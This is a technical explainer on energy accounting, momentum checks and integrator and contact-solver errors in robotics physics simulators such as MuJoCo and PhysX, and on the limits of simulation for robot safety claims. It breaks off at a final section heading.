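# Energy Accounting and Other Physical Checks on Simulated Robots and Agents, and the Limits of Testing in Simulation

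## How a physics simulator moves a robot and how its energy is accounted for

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Robotics researchers train and test robots in simulators because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly at little cost beyond electricity. The simulator's physics engine calculates the forces and moves the bodies forward in time. MuJoCo and NVIDIA's PhysX are two engines often used in robotics. A policy, usually a trained neural network, turns the robot's observations into actions. An embodied agent is any program that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a simulated person.

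Energy accounting tests the physics engine rather than the policy. If a simulated arm gains more energy during a run than its motors and other outside forces could have supplied, then some force in the simulation had no physical source, and whatever the arm did afterwards is suspect. Robot testing mostly skips this check. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that well-known suites of simulated tasks fix the tasks and the protocol and "treat the simulator as faithful physics".

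Suppose a manufacturer reports that its robot arm never exceeded a safe speed in 10,000 simulated runs. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that the simulated arm's true violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This result applies to the real arm only if several conditions hold. The simulated motors must be as strong as the real ones, since a motor that is too weak can't overspeed. The simulated links must weigh the same as the real links. When the arm hits a table, the physics engine must push back about as hard as a real table does. The simulated arm must also have been able to exceed the limit. If the engine was set to cap joint speeds at the safe value, the lack of violations shows only that the cap worked.

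### One time step

A physics engine advances the simulated world in short, discrete steps, each covering a length of time called the time step, *h*. MuJoCo's default time step is 2 milliseconds, according to its *XML Reference*. RoboTwin, one of the task suites that Zhou and colleagues examined, runs PhysX at 4 milliseconds. Each action of the policy there lasts for tens of steps, during which the engine computes the motion without further input from the policy.

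Within a step the engine goes through roughly this sequence:

1. It reads the state, meaning the position and velocity of every joint and every loose object, and computes where each body is.
2. It turns the policy's command into actuator forces. A common type of simulated motor acts like a spring with a damper: force = stiffness × (target position − position) + damping × (target velocity − velocity).
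3. It detects contacts, which are pairs of bodies whose surfaces touch or overlap.
4. It solves for the forces at the joints and contacts. It has to find them together, because the force under one foot of a robot depends on the force under the other.
5. It updates the velocities from the accelerations and the positions from the velocities, and the clock moves on by *h*.

The order varies slightly between engines. In the 26 stages listed in its *Computation* chapter, MuJoCo detects contacts before computing motor forces, because contacts depend only on positions. DART, another robotics engine, first updates the velocities as if there were no contacts, then corrects them with contact impulses (force multiplied by the time it acts), and finally moves the bodies, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

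The collision shapes in step 3 often differ from the shapes drawn on the screen. MuJoCo draws a hollow mesh as hollow, but for collisions it uses the mesh's convex hull, the shape that shrink-wrap would take around the object. A bowl made from a single mesh therefore collides as if it were filled in, unless the user first cuts it into convex pieces.

By default, MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations for invalid or extremely large values, and if it finds any, it resets the state and raises a warning. A count of speed violations can therefore miss a run that became numerically unstable, because the log may show the robot back in its starting pose instead of moving very fast. For this reason, the warnings belong in the report alongside the speeds.

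### The equation of motion

Steps 4 and 5 rest on Newton's second law, in a version for machines with joints. Gu and Yan (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Closure*, who test whether predicted motions of mechanical linkages obey mechanics, use a form that keeps the sources of force apart. With room for more than their one motor, it reads:

$$M\ddot q + c + G = Q_{\text{act}} + Q_{\text{ext}} + Q_{f} + J^{\mathsf T}\lambda$$

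Here $q$ is the list of joint positions, $\dot q$ their velocities and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. $M$ is the inertia, which determines how much torque it takes to accelerate each joint. It changes with posture, so an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term $c$ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which come from the motion itself. An example is the pull that straightens a forearm when the upper arm swings fast. $G$ is gravity.

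On the right, $Q_{\text{act}}$ is the forces and torques from the motors, $Q_{\text{ext}}$ is any outside push, such as a shove from a person, and $Q_f$ is friction in the joints. The last term is the constraint forces, which keep a hinge together, stop a joint at the end of its range and keep a foot from sinking into the floor. $\lambda$ contains the sizes of those forces, and $J^{\mathsf T}$ converts, for example, a force at a fingertip into the resulting torques at the shoulder and elbow.

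At the start of step 4, the engine has everything except the acceleration $\ddot q$ and the constraint force $\lambda$. Once it has $\lambda$, it can get $\ddot q$ with one matrix operation. MuJoCo's developers describe finding the constraint force as the hard part. With perfectly rigid contacts and friction, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. They complain that many popular engines get around this with "poorly-documented shortcuts", but they are promoting their own engine, which also approximates by making every contact slightly soft. The comparison of five engines covers how much such choices change the results.

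### Limits that come from the equation, and limits that come from clipping

A real robot can't pull its elbow apart, exert more torque than its motors can produce, or ignore gravity. A simulated robot obeys these limits for different reasons, some of which ensure that the limits hold more reliably than others.

Gravity and the joints are in the equation. An engine that describes a robot by its joint angles has no variable for a hinge coming apart, so the hinge can't come apart. NVIDIA's manual for PhysX claims zero joint error by design for robots in this form. End stops are also in the equation, as constraint forces, but the solver has to find forces that respect them, and it can fail. The manual gives the example of a finger with two links that presses on a box. A very stiff motor drives the first joint downwards, and the second joint has a stop that should keep it from bending backwards.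 PhysX handles the motor, stop and contact in turn, then repeats the round, and each result overwrites the one before. Contact comes last, so its result stands and the finger bends backwards through its stop. More rounds don't help, because none of the three ever yields. NVIDIA recommends making the motor less stiff, lowering its maximum force or shortening the time step.

Simulators usually limit motor torque by clipping it. The engine computes the force from the spring-and-damper formula and, if the result exceeds the maximum, applies the maximum instead. A reply in the forum thread *Clarification on Joint Drive Behavior with Max Force in Omniverse* describes PhysX this way, and the comments in MuJoCo's *MjActuator.cs* describe similar clamps on both the command and the force. Clipping is a crude but decent model of a motor. Real motors also lose torque as they speed up, which becomes important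 with the four-legged robot. An energy account has to use the force after clipping, because that is the force that moved the arm.

An engine that clips a joint's speed, by contrast, follows no physical law and removes energy without any force in the equation. NVIDIA's *physics-joint-max-velocity* rule nevertheless requires a positive speed limit on every motor-driven PhysX joint, partly because unrealistic speeds can destabilise the simulation. The limit is also unreliable. The Unity game engine uses PhysX, and its manual page *ArticulationBody.maxJointVelocity* warns that the cap is applied before the simulation step, so the speed may exceed it afterwards. A bug report on a similar setting, Unity's *ArticulationBody.maxLinearVelocity doesn't limit velocity when forces are applied to the articulation body*, received the same explanation. Unity suggests limiting the motor's force instead,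 as the more realistic choice. For the 10,000 runs, a speed cap is a problem because it can hide overspeed that real motors would have produced and may let through overspeed caused by a faulty contact.

A simulation also leaves out any limits and losses that nobody modelled, such as slack in the gears, a hot motor or a snagged cable. Some are absent by default. In MuJoCo, the density and viscosity of the air are both zero unless the user changes them, so a standard robot moves as if in a vacuum. Leaving out the air matters a lot for a drone but hardly at all for a slow arm.

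A simulation can also contain forces that have no real-world counterpart. MuJoCo lets users define a joint's damping with a polynomial, and with the wrong coefficients the "damper" pushes in the direction of motion and adds energy. The model compiler does not check for this. Contacts produce more of these forces, because the engine has to push overlapping bodies apart, using energy that no motor supplied.

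### The energy account

An energy account is a running comparison between the mechanical energy of a system and the work that every listed source has done on it. The energy is the kinetic energy plus the energy of height:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{\mathsf T} M \dot q + \sum_i m_i\, g\, h_i$$

where $m_i$ and $h_i$ are the mass and height of body $i$. The work-energy residual, as Gu and Yan define it, is the part of the energy change that the listed sources do not explain:

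$$r_E(t) = E(t) - E(0) - \int_0^t Q^{\mathsf T}\dot q \; ds, \qquad Q = Q_{\text{act}} + Q_{\text{ext}} + Q_f$$

The product $Q^{\mathsf T}\dot q$ is power, force times speed summed over the joints. $Q$ excludes gravity because $E$ already includes gravitational potential energy, so adding gravity to $Q$ would count it twice. $Q$ also excludes the constraint forces, because an ideal hinge exerts force only in directions in which its parts can't move and so does no work.

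Suppose a 2 kg gripper rises 0.3 m from rest and ends up moving at 1 m/s. It has gained 5.9 joules of potential energy and 1 joule of kinetic energy, or 6.9 in total. If the motors added 7.5 joules and friction removed 0.9, the gain should have been 6.6 joules. The difference, about 0.3 joules, is the residual. A positive residual means something unlisted added energy to the gripper, and a negative one means something unlisted removed it. The residual is a running total, so an early gain and a later loss can cancel. Gu and Yan therefore score its largest absolute value over the whole motion rather than its final value.

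Contacts complicate this account. A box that lands on the floor should lose energy, and a soft contact acts as a small spring that stores energy and returns some of it. Unless the account includes the work done by contacts, ordinary bumps will add to the residual. Stress-analysis software provides an example of a complete account. *Statement of energy balance*, a page from the manual of one such program, lists ten terms, including separate ones for the work of contact penalties and constraint penalties, which are artificial forces that push back when surfaces overlap or a constraint slips. Another term, "artificial" strain energy, includes energy stored in the program's own numerical corrections, and a large value means that the user should refine the model. The total should stay constant, and in practice it does so to within about 1%.

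A one percent energy error is one percent of the total energy of everything in the simulation. If the total is 1,000 joules, the error is 10 joules, enough to throw a 200-gram cup at 10 m/s. When a heavy robot accounts for most of the energy, a light object can fly off impossibly without the total error looking large, so it is worth tracking each object's energy separately.

Physics engines for robotics offer limited energy accounting. MuJoCo can report kinetic and potential energy, but the option is off by default and the result excludes energy in constraints, including contacts. Its developers nevertheless call energy monitoring one of the best ways to assess the accuracy of a complex simulation when the system should conserve energy. Algoryx's *energy calculations* page describes an energy manager in the company's engine, to which the user adds bodies one by one. The manager counts all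 external forces as dissipative, so it puts a push that speeds a body up in the same category as a braking force.

### Forces that do no work

Power is force times speed. A force on a body that isn't moving therefore has no power, however large the force is, and the energy account can't see it. Gu and Yan make this exact for a linkage that a single crank drives. They compute a torque residual $r_\tau$, the gap between the crank torque that the motion requires and the torque that the motor supplied, and for any motion that the linkage's geometry allows, the two residuals obey

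$$r_E(t) = \int_0^t r_\tau(s)\,\omega(s)\, ds$$

with $\omega$ the speed of the crank. When $\omega$ is zero, $r_\tau$ can be anything and $r_E$ stays flat.

An energy account cannot detect an error in a force that does no work, which is a serious gap for robot safety. When a simulated gripper holds a person's wrist still against a table, the engine may compute a force of 50 newtons or of 500. Nothing moves, so the work is zero and the account balances either way, although the larger force is much more dangerous to the person. The account also misses errors in forces at right angles to the motion, because they turn a body without speeding it up.

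A momentum balance can catch some simulation errors. A system's total momentum changes at a rate equal to the total external force, so the external forces on a robot standing still must sum to zero. A 50 kg robot weighs about 490 newtons. If the simulator reports a total upward force of 600 newtons from the floor while the robot stands still, either an unexplained force of about 110 newtons is pushing the robot down or the reported floor forces are wrong. The same check works for torques and angular momentum.

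An energy check alone would miss the crushed wrist, but it catches some errors that a momentum check misses. If two 1 kg blocks at rest overlap slightly, the engine may push them apart at 2 m/s each. The pushes are equal and opposite, so the total momentum stays at zero, but the kinetic energy rises from zero to 4 joules.

The most direct check is to compute the forces that the equation of motion requires for the simulated motion and compare them with the forces that the engine applied. MuJoCo has another option for this, also off by default. It runs the equation backwards, from acceleration to force, and records the mismatch, which shows when the solver stopped before reaching a proper solution. But motion alone doesn't always determine the forces. MuJoCo's developers give the example of someone who pushes against a wall without moving. If the wall is perfectly rigid, the motion is the same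 however hard the person pushes. MuJoCo can calculate the force because it models the wall as slightly soft, so the result is only as accurate as the assumed softness. On a real robot, finding the force in such a case requires a force sensor.

### A spring that gains energy from arithmetic

Some unaccounted work comes from the way the engine advances from one time step to the next, not from any force. A simple example is a 1 kg mass on a frictionless spring with a stiffness of 100 N/m, which gives an angular frequency $\omega$ of 10 radians per second. When the spring is stretched by 0.1 m and released, it stores 0.5 joules, and the system's total energy should stay at that value forever. The engine simulates this system with a time step of 0.01 s.

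The most obvious update rule, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + h v$$

In the first step the spring pulls with 10 newtons and the velocity goes from 0 to −0.1 m/s. The position, which the rule computes from the old velocity of zero, does not change. So the mass now has 0.005 joules of kinetic energy while the spring still holds its full 0.5. Nobody paid for the 0.005. Squaring and adding the two formulas shows that this happens at every step, because the cross terms cancel:

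$$v_{\text{new}}^2 + \omega^2 x_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

The energy is half the mass times this sum, so each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (0.1)² = 1.01. A second contains 100 steps, and 1.01 to the hundredth power is about 2.7. After ten seconds the energy has grown by a factor of about 21,000, even though the spring force in the model was correct throughout.

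Semi-implicit Euler changes one symbol. It updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the *new* velocity, $x_{\text{new}} = x + h v_{\text{new}}$. MuJoCo's developers consider this strictly better and don't implement the explicit rule at all; the manual of ArtiSynth, a toolkit for biomechanics, has the same scheme under the name symplectic Euler. With this rule the energy is not quite constant, but another quantity is:

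$$v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$$

The first two terms, multiplied by half the mass, give the energy. The third is at most $h\omega/2$ times their sum in magnitude, which is 5% here. Since the whole expression stays constant, the energy can't drift. It oscillates between 0.476 and 0.526 joules, however long the simulation runs.

This protection holds only when $h\omega < 2$. Beyond that point the expression is still constant, but its level curves are hyperbolas instead of ellipses, so position and velocity can grow without bound. As a rule of thumb, MuJoCo's manual recommends a time step below about 2 divided by the highest natural frequency in the model. For the spring above, that limit is 0.2 s. Stiff motor controllers also act as springs, and at 1,000 radians per second the limit is 2 milliseconds, which is MuJoCo's default step. DART's developers warn that many controller settings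 that are stable at 1,000 steps per second will be unstable at 60.

Fully implicit Euler evaluates the force at the end of the step and divides the energy by 1.01 at each step. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) evaluates the force four times per step and combines the results.

| Update rule | Energy after 1 s (start: 0.5 J) |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.35 J |
| Semi-implicit Euler | between 0.476 and 0.526 J |
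| Fully implicit Euler | 0.18 J |
| Runge-Kutta (RK4) | 0.500 J |

A rule that loses energy is less likely to make the simulation explode than one that gains it, but it is worse for testing a claim about maximum speed. Gained energy is usually obvious because the robot flies off the screen, whereas lost energy only makes every robot look a bit slower and gentler than it is.

The bound for semi-implicit Euler on a single spring does not automatically carry over to robots. MuJoCo includes a model of a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under both MuJoCo's Euler method and the method its developers recommend for most models. The same pendulum loses energy under a more implicit method and conserves it well under RK4. In September 2026 the developers added an integrator that keeps stiff springs stable at time steps far beyond the usual limit, but it adds extra damping.

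Gu and Yan measured how the choice of integration rule affects a learned model of mechanics. They trained a model called KeyCLD twice on the same linkages, once with an Euler rule and once with RK4, and gave it exact starting positions and velocities. In all 324 forecasts, the rods kept their lengths and the joints stayed together, so the geometric checks did not distinguish the two versions. But the mean torque error was 4.56 newton-metres with Euler and 0.72 with RK4, and the energy error fell from 22.5 joules to 2.9. Neither version met the energy target in any forecast.

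A residual above zero doesn't by itself prove there is a phantom force. The usual test is to shorten the time step and see whether the residual shrinks. For the semi-implicit spring, halving the step roughly halves the wobble. If the residual doesn't shrink with the step, the next thing to check for is a missing entry or a force without a source. The auditor's method of calculating work can also introduce an error. In the first step of the spring example, calculating work from the force and the old velocity gives zero, although the mass gained 0.005 joules. Using the average of the old and new velocities instead gives exactly 0.005.

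### Verification and validation

The spring test checks whether a simulator solves its own equations correctly, which engineers call verification. Validation compares the simulator's results with measurements of the real system. The energy residual, the momentum balance and the backwards run of the equation of motion are all verification when they use only the simulator's own numbers.

A simulator can pass verification and still be wrong about the world. If a simulated floor has twice the friction of the real one, the robot will stop in half the distance, but the energy account will still balance because it uses the modelled friction. Only a measurement on the real floor reveals the mistake. Such measurements are most needed for contact. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which physics engines gave different results from one another on identical scenes and on recordings of real impacts.

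Validation can also fail if it checks only motion. Gu and Yan note that scaling every mass in KeyCLD, the stored energy and the motor strength by the same factor leaves every acceleration unchanged. So a simulated arm with half the real arm's mass and motors half as strong can reproduce the real arm's recorded free movements exactly, and its energy account will still balance. The speeds from the 10,000 runs would then be right for the real arm, but the real arm would carry twice as much energy into a collision as the simulator computed.

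## Five physics engines tested for energy and momentum errors

The same simulated robot can drop a cup in one physics engine and hold it in another, because each engine takes different shortcuts when it solves for the contact forces. To see how much the shortcuts matter, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, ran identical models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, PhysX and ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine). The researchers disclose that they developed MuJoCo, which won most of the robotics tests. The rankings are now out of date, but the test scenes are still useful because anyone can rebuild them in a current engine.

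Roboticists had good reason to want physics engines compared. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams controlled a simulated humanoid called Atlas. An experienced and well-funded group built the simulation on ODE, but the simulation was only "borderline usable" for at least six months of the nine-month programme. Problems with grasping with a many-jointed hand lasted even longer.

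### The test scenes

To make the models identical, Erez and colleagues used only features that all five engines shared: hinge joints, spheres, capsules, a flat floor and simple friction without bounce. They also switched off artificial damping of the bodies as far as each engine allowed. They built four scenes:

- **Grasp.** An arm with 35 joints, modelled on the Shadow Hand, clenches its fingers around a capsule and swings it about.
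- **Humanoid.** A figure with 25 degrees of freedom falls to the floor and wiggles as its motors follow a fixed rhythm.
- **Planar chain.** Five links on frictionless hinges swing freely in a plane.
- **Capsules.** A heap of 27 loose capsules drops onto the floor, much like the stacking demos that game developers use.

Most of these scenes have no known correct answer, so the researchers compared each engine with itself. They ran it at a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. Then they restarted it from points along the reference with larger steps, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference over a short stretch. The stretches had to be short because a falling humanoid is nearly chaotic, and even a perfect engine would follow a different path after a small deviation.

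MuJoCo had the smallest energy and momentum errors, by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok had the largest. The engines' relative speed depended on the scene. MuJoCo ran 14,500 steps per second on the humanoid, compared with 3,800 for PhysX, but only 3,600 on the capsules, compared with 23,700 for ODE.

This measure detects only errors from large time steps. For example, an engine that omitted gravity at every step size would still score well.

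### The grasp test

For the grasp scene, Erez and colleagues also looked for the largest time step at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end of the run. They tried steps that differed by factors of two, so each figure is only that accurate.

| Engine | Largest time step that kept the grasp |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 0.25 ms |
| Bullet | 0.03 ms |

Havok has no entry because the researchers couldn't get a finger controller to work in it. The other four engines all held the capsule when the time step was small enough, so their contact models all predict that the grasp should hold. At larger time steps, the researchers write, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model".

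Part of the roughly 500-fold gap between MuJoCo and Bullet may come from the finger controllers. MuJoCo's built-in controller computes damping implicitly, from the velocity at the end of the step. For ODE and Bullet, the researchers wrote controllers with explicit damping, which uses the velocity at the start. If a fingertip weighs 10 grams and is 2 centimetres long, the explicit damping in this test would overshoot so far at steps above about 0.5 milliseconds that the fingertip would swing faster after every step, gaining energy. Implicit damping doesn't have this problem. Bullet had its own damping, which was probably more stable, but the researchers didn't use it, to treat the engines uniformly. Judging by the DARPA contest, they doubted that implicit damping would let ODE run with steps much longer than 1 millisecond. They left open whether better tuning could help the game engines.

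Rerunning a grasp at half the time step is a useful check in a safety test. If the robot drops the object at one step size and holds it at the other, the result depends on the step size, and a success rate from either run is weak evidence of how the real hand would perform.

### Energy, momentum and the missing Coriolis forces

For energy and momentum, the correct behavior was known. The astronaut model is the humanoid without gravity or a floor. No external force acts on it, so its total linear and angular momentum must stay constant, even while its motors move its limbs. If the motors, joint limits and self-contacts are also turned off, its kinetic energy must stay constant too. The planar chain model needs no changes to conserve energy and angular momentum, but its anchor can exert a force on it, so its linear momentum varies.

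No engine was the most accurate on every test. MuJoCo with Runge-Kutta integration conserved energy best by orders of magnitude, but the method lost its advantage in scenes with contact. ODE conserved the astronaut's angular momentum very well. The engines that track every body separately conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which tracks joint angles. In those engines, a joint applies equal and opposite pushes to the two bodies it connects, so the total can drift only through rounding. MuJoCo calculates the total from joint angles that are slightly off.

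Erez and colleagues, citing developer forums, report that PhysX and Havok had the more basic fault of ignoring Coriolis forces. In an engine that tracks bodies separately, the missing part is the gyroscopic torque, which makes a lopsided spinning object wobble. The researchers considered both engines unsuitable for robotics where accuracy matters.

An energy check can miss this fault. A floating body with moments of inertia of 1 and 2 kg·m² about two of its axes, spinning at 1 radian per second about each of them at once, has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. An engine without the gyroscopic torque keeps the spin axis fixed and turns the body around it. The energy stays at exactly 1.5 joules, because the missing torque acts at right angles to the spin and does no work. But within 2.2 seconds, the angular momentum has changed by 63% of its size, although nothing has touched the body. The angular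 momentum check detects the error immediately. The planar chain can't reveal it, because links that swing in a plane have no gyroscopic torque.

Whether the 2015 finding still applies to PhysX may depend on the version, the settings and whether the body is a loose object or part of a jointed robot. A user can check by spinning a box with three different side lengths about a skewed axis, in zero gravity and with all damping off, and logging its angular momentum. If the direction of the angular momentum changes steadily and the change doesn't shrink with the time step, the gyroscopic torque is missing.

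### What has changed since 2015

The game engines' main handicap in 2015 was tracking every body separately and then forcing the bodies together at the joints. Bullet has since made joint coordinates its default, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), which reimplemented the main contact solvers. PhysX now offers joint coordinates for robots too.

Much of the field has moved to graphics processors, which run thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands that learn, reports that OpenAI needed 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards to teach a Shadow Hand to turn a cube, while Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator built on PhysX, reproduced the result in under an hour on a single graphics card. Of the 113 learning methods in the survey, 35 use Isaac Gym.

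Faster simulation introduced new settings that affect the physics. In MuJoCo Playground, a set of robot tasks for graphics processors, the computing time for contact depends on the number of possible contacts rather than the number that occur. The developers therefore limited contacts by hand for some tasks. If a limit is too low for a scene, the simulator may apply no contact force between some touching bodies.

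A simulator's name also no longer identifies its physics engine. Abuelsamen points out that an experiment reported as "Isaac Lab", Isaac Gym's successor, may run on PhysX 5 or on a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and that the two make different contact errors. That version of MuJoCo also lacks two of the original's solver features. Isaac Lab's paper gives no physics time step or solver iteration count for any task. Repeating a safety test requires both, along with the engine version and the solver.

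### The laws of contact and the solvers that relax them

Le Lidec and colleagues describe three laws that rigid bodies in contact should obey. The Signorini condition covers the force at right angles to the surface. Bodies may not overlap, the force may push but never pull, and there may be no force across a gap:

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f_n \ge 0, \qquad \phi f_n = 0$$

where $\phi$ is the gap and $f_n$ the normal force. Coulomb's law limits friction to the normal force times the friction coefficient, $\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$. Drawn as arrows, the allowed forces fill a cone. The maximum dissipation principle says that when a body slides, friction removes energy as fast as it can, which means that it acts at full strength directly against the sliding.

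A contact with a fixed surface can't add energy if it obeys these three laws, because the normal force acts only while the body isn't moving away from the surface, and friction only opposes motion. If such a contact does add energy in simulation, the solver has broken one of the laws or the time-stepping has introduced an error.

Solvers break the laws because obeying all three at once means solving the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier, called a nonlinear complementarity problem. Each family of solvers relaxes something:

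| Type of contact problem | Engines | Signorini condition | Round friction cone | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | yes | no | no |
| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake | no | yes | yes |
| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | yes | yes | no |
| Full nonlinear problem | research solvers | yes | yes | yes |

**Linear complementarity** replaces the round cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. The pyramid's corners stick out beyond the cone, so in the form that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction along a diagonal can be 41% too strong. Friction is also biased towards the corners, and when they slid a cube straight along one axis, it veered sideways. The energy account still balances, as it did for the floor whose friction was too high.

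Projected Gauss-Seidel, the usual method for this kind of problem, solves the contacts one at a time and cycles through them repeatedly. It can leave forces that cancel each other out. On a cube at rest, Le Lidec and colleagues found friction forces at the corners that stretched the cube without moving it. These forces do no work either, so the energy is correct even though the simulated force readings are wrong. The method also fails when weights differ too much. With a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1-gram cube, it reached its iteration limit before finding a solution. A heavy arm holding a light object has the same problem in milder form.

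**Convex relaxation** changes the problem into one with a single best answer, which a solver can find reliably. The price is that a sliding body can feel the floor without touching it. The body hovers at a height of about

$$\text{time step} \times \mu \times \text{sliding speed}$$

At a step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 1 millimetre. To reach that height, the body has to rise while the floor pushes on it, so the normal force does positive work, which violates the Signorini condition. In the basic version of the relaxed problem, this work exactly cancels the energy that friction removes. Le Lidec and colleagues slid a cube across a plane and compared its energy with the exact solution. With the convex model, the energy was far off and the cube bounced. RaiSim's method came closer but removed too little energy, and only the full nonlinear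 problem matched the exact solution well.

Whether this hovering matters for robots is still debated. With rigid contacts, it shrinks with the time step. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025), which presents a rival integrator, reports that in versions that also soften the contact, such as MuJoCo's, the hovering also depends on the contact's damping and persists however small the step. An auditor could mistake this error for a missing force, rather than a known effect of the solver, because it remains at smaller time steps.

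**Compliant contact** lets bodies sink into each other slightly and push back like springs. This can be a better model than rigid contact, since real materials deform. Kurtz and Castro note that engineering software has used experimentally validated compliant models for decades. The model becomes a problem when its softness isn't based on a material. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise MuJoCo for setting the softness from the inertia of the touching bodies to make the problem easier to solve. As a result, an object's weight doesn't affect how deep it sinks. A 10 kg box and a 1 kg box rest at the same depth in MuJoCo, whereas on a real foam mat the heavier box would sink further.

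Many compliant models also replace sticking friction with a very slow slide. In the friction formula that Kurtz and Castro build on, a cup held in a gripper at half its friction limit slips at 0.58 times a chosen "stiction speed". With their setting of 0.1 mm/s, the cup slips 3.5 mm in a minute. At 1 cm/s, the default in the biomechanics simulator Simbody, it would slip 35 cm, so the gripper would drop it. The energy account would still balance, because friction dissipates exactly the potential energy the cup loses as it sinks.

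Le Lidec and colleagues then tested whether the choice of contact model changes how a robot walks. They simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with a controller that continually replans its steps. On flat ground with good grip, the contact model made almost no difference to the robot's speed. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres, the robot's speed soon differed between models. Even the solver for the full nonlinear problem sometimes reached its iteration limit there and violated the physical laws it was supposed to enforce. They conclude that no existing method is fully satisfactory. They used their own versions of the RaiSim and Drake solvers, which may behave differently from the released ones. They also have ties to two of the software libraries underlying their test program. Running everything on the same base let them compare contact models without differences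 between five collision detectors affecting the results.

When training a policy, a small, known contact error is often better than a simulation that crashes. Whether such an error is acceptable in support of a safety claim depends on the claim. A hover of 1 millimetre doesn't matter for a robot's walking speed, but it could change whether a simulated finger catches on the edge of a guard.

### A report of MuJoCo contacts that add energy

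Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction*, report a case in which MuJoCo's contacts seem to have added energy. They compared MuJoCo with their own method, Unicomp, which solves the full nonlinear problem and treats a whole contact patch as one point. In both programs, a spring-like controller pulled a 34 g sphere towards a target, and the sphere pushed a 0.8 kg object across a floor.

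With a maximum push of 1 newton, the object did not move and the two programs agreed. With 10 newtons it slid, and in MuJoCo fluctuating contact forces pushed it slightly off course. In the last scene, the sphere hit the object at an angle and tipped it up. In MuJoCo, the object repeatedly sank into the floor, and its kinetic energy rose sharply. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to energy that this overlap added.

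This is plausible, since an engine has to push overlapping bodies apart, but the evidence is weak. Huang and colleagues were testing their own rival method, and they don't give MuJoCo's time step or contact settings. A different softness or a smaller step might have reduced the overlap. They also plotted only the object's kinetic and potential energy. The sphere was pushing the object too, so its work may account for some of the rise. To show that the floor added energy, they would have to subtract the sphere's work and repeat the run with smaller steps to see whether the surplus remained.

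### How engines and tools check themselves

The energy manager in Algoryx's engine reports some of the quantities needed for such an account. For each body, it gives the change in kinetic and potential energy over the last time step, and the energy lost to velocity damping and external forces. It can do the same for constraints, and it reports the work done by motors.

The manager counts both pushes and braking forces as dissipative, so an auditor who wants to know whether something pushed the robot has to log the external forces separately. With stiff constraints, it separates stored energy from lost energy correctly only if the constraint starts out satisfied and the bodies are moving in directions the constraint allows. Phantom energy often comes from constraints that start out violated, such as when the user has placed one part slightly inside another, so the split is least reliable in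 the cases an auditor most needs to check.

Kurtz and Castro's CENIC controls the error while the simulation runs. The user chooses an accuracy instead of a time step. The program computes each step twice, once as a single full step and once as two half steps, and compares the resulting positions. If they differ by more than the chosen accuracy, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. If they agree closely, the next step can be longer.

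In Kurtz and Castro's main test, a human operator remotely controlled a real robot that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then tipped them onto a wire dish rack. The researchers replayed the motion in simulation. With a fixed time step, objects passed through the walls or rattled until the researchers cut the step to 1 millisecond, which slowed the simulation to a fifth of real-time speed. With error control, the simulation ran more than three times faster than real time without visible faults. The simulated objects didn't follow the real ones exactly, as expected in such a chaotic scene.

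In another test, a gripper held a small peg between two fixed fingers. With an older integrator, which also controlled its error, the peg's position looked right for a while, but the contact forces were extremely noisy throughout. The gripper eventually dropped the peg, which a viewer could not have predicted from the animation alone.

CENIC's accuracy setting doesn't guarantee that energy is right. Kurtz and Castro simulated a ball that should have bounced forever without losing height. Over 11 bounces it lost energy, and the loss shrank only in proportion to the time step. A second method's loss shrank with the square of the step, but that method was 5 to 20 times slower in a cluttered scene. They chose the faster one because, they argue, robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation. They also check the error only in positions, because velocities jump at every impact and checking them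 would force the program to take tiny steps. That makes sense for a dish rack, but a claim about how hard a robot arm hits someone depends on the jump in velocity, which needs a separate check.

Kurtz and Castro also simulated dropping Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, onto the ground with a fixed time step of 1 millisecond. It sank up to 31 millimetres into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 millimetres in CENIC. These figures show how much overlap a user can get with default settings, but they can't be used to rank the engines because the default stiffnesses differ. In Abuelsamen's survey of 15 engines, only two came with a paper that reported an overlap depth.

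Scenes with conserved quantities, such as the astronaut, are easy to automate because a program can generate thousands of them without needing the correct motion for any. It picks a random pose and random joint speeds, switches off gravity and contact, runs the engine, and compares the momentum at the start and end. A second run at half the time step helps to distinguish ordinary numerical error from a missing force. Each quantity needs its own limit, since the spinning box from earlier would pass any limit on energy but fail almost any limit on angular momentum. Because the test leaves out contact, it can't show whether the engine simulates a grasp correctly.

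### Damping that hides a wrong model

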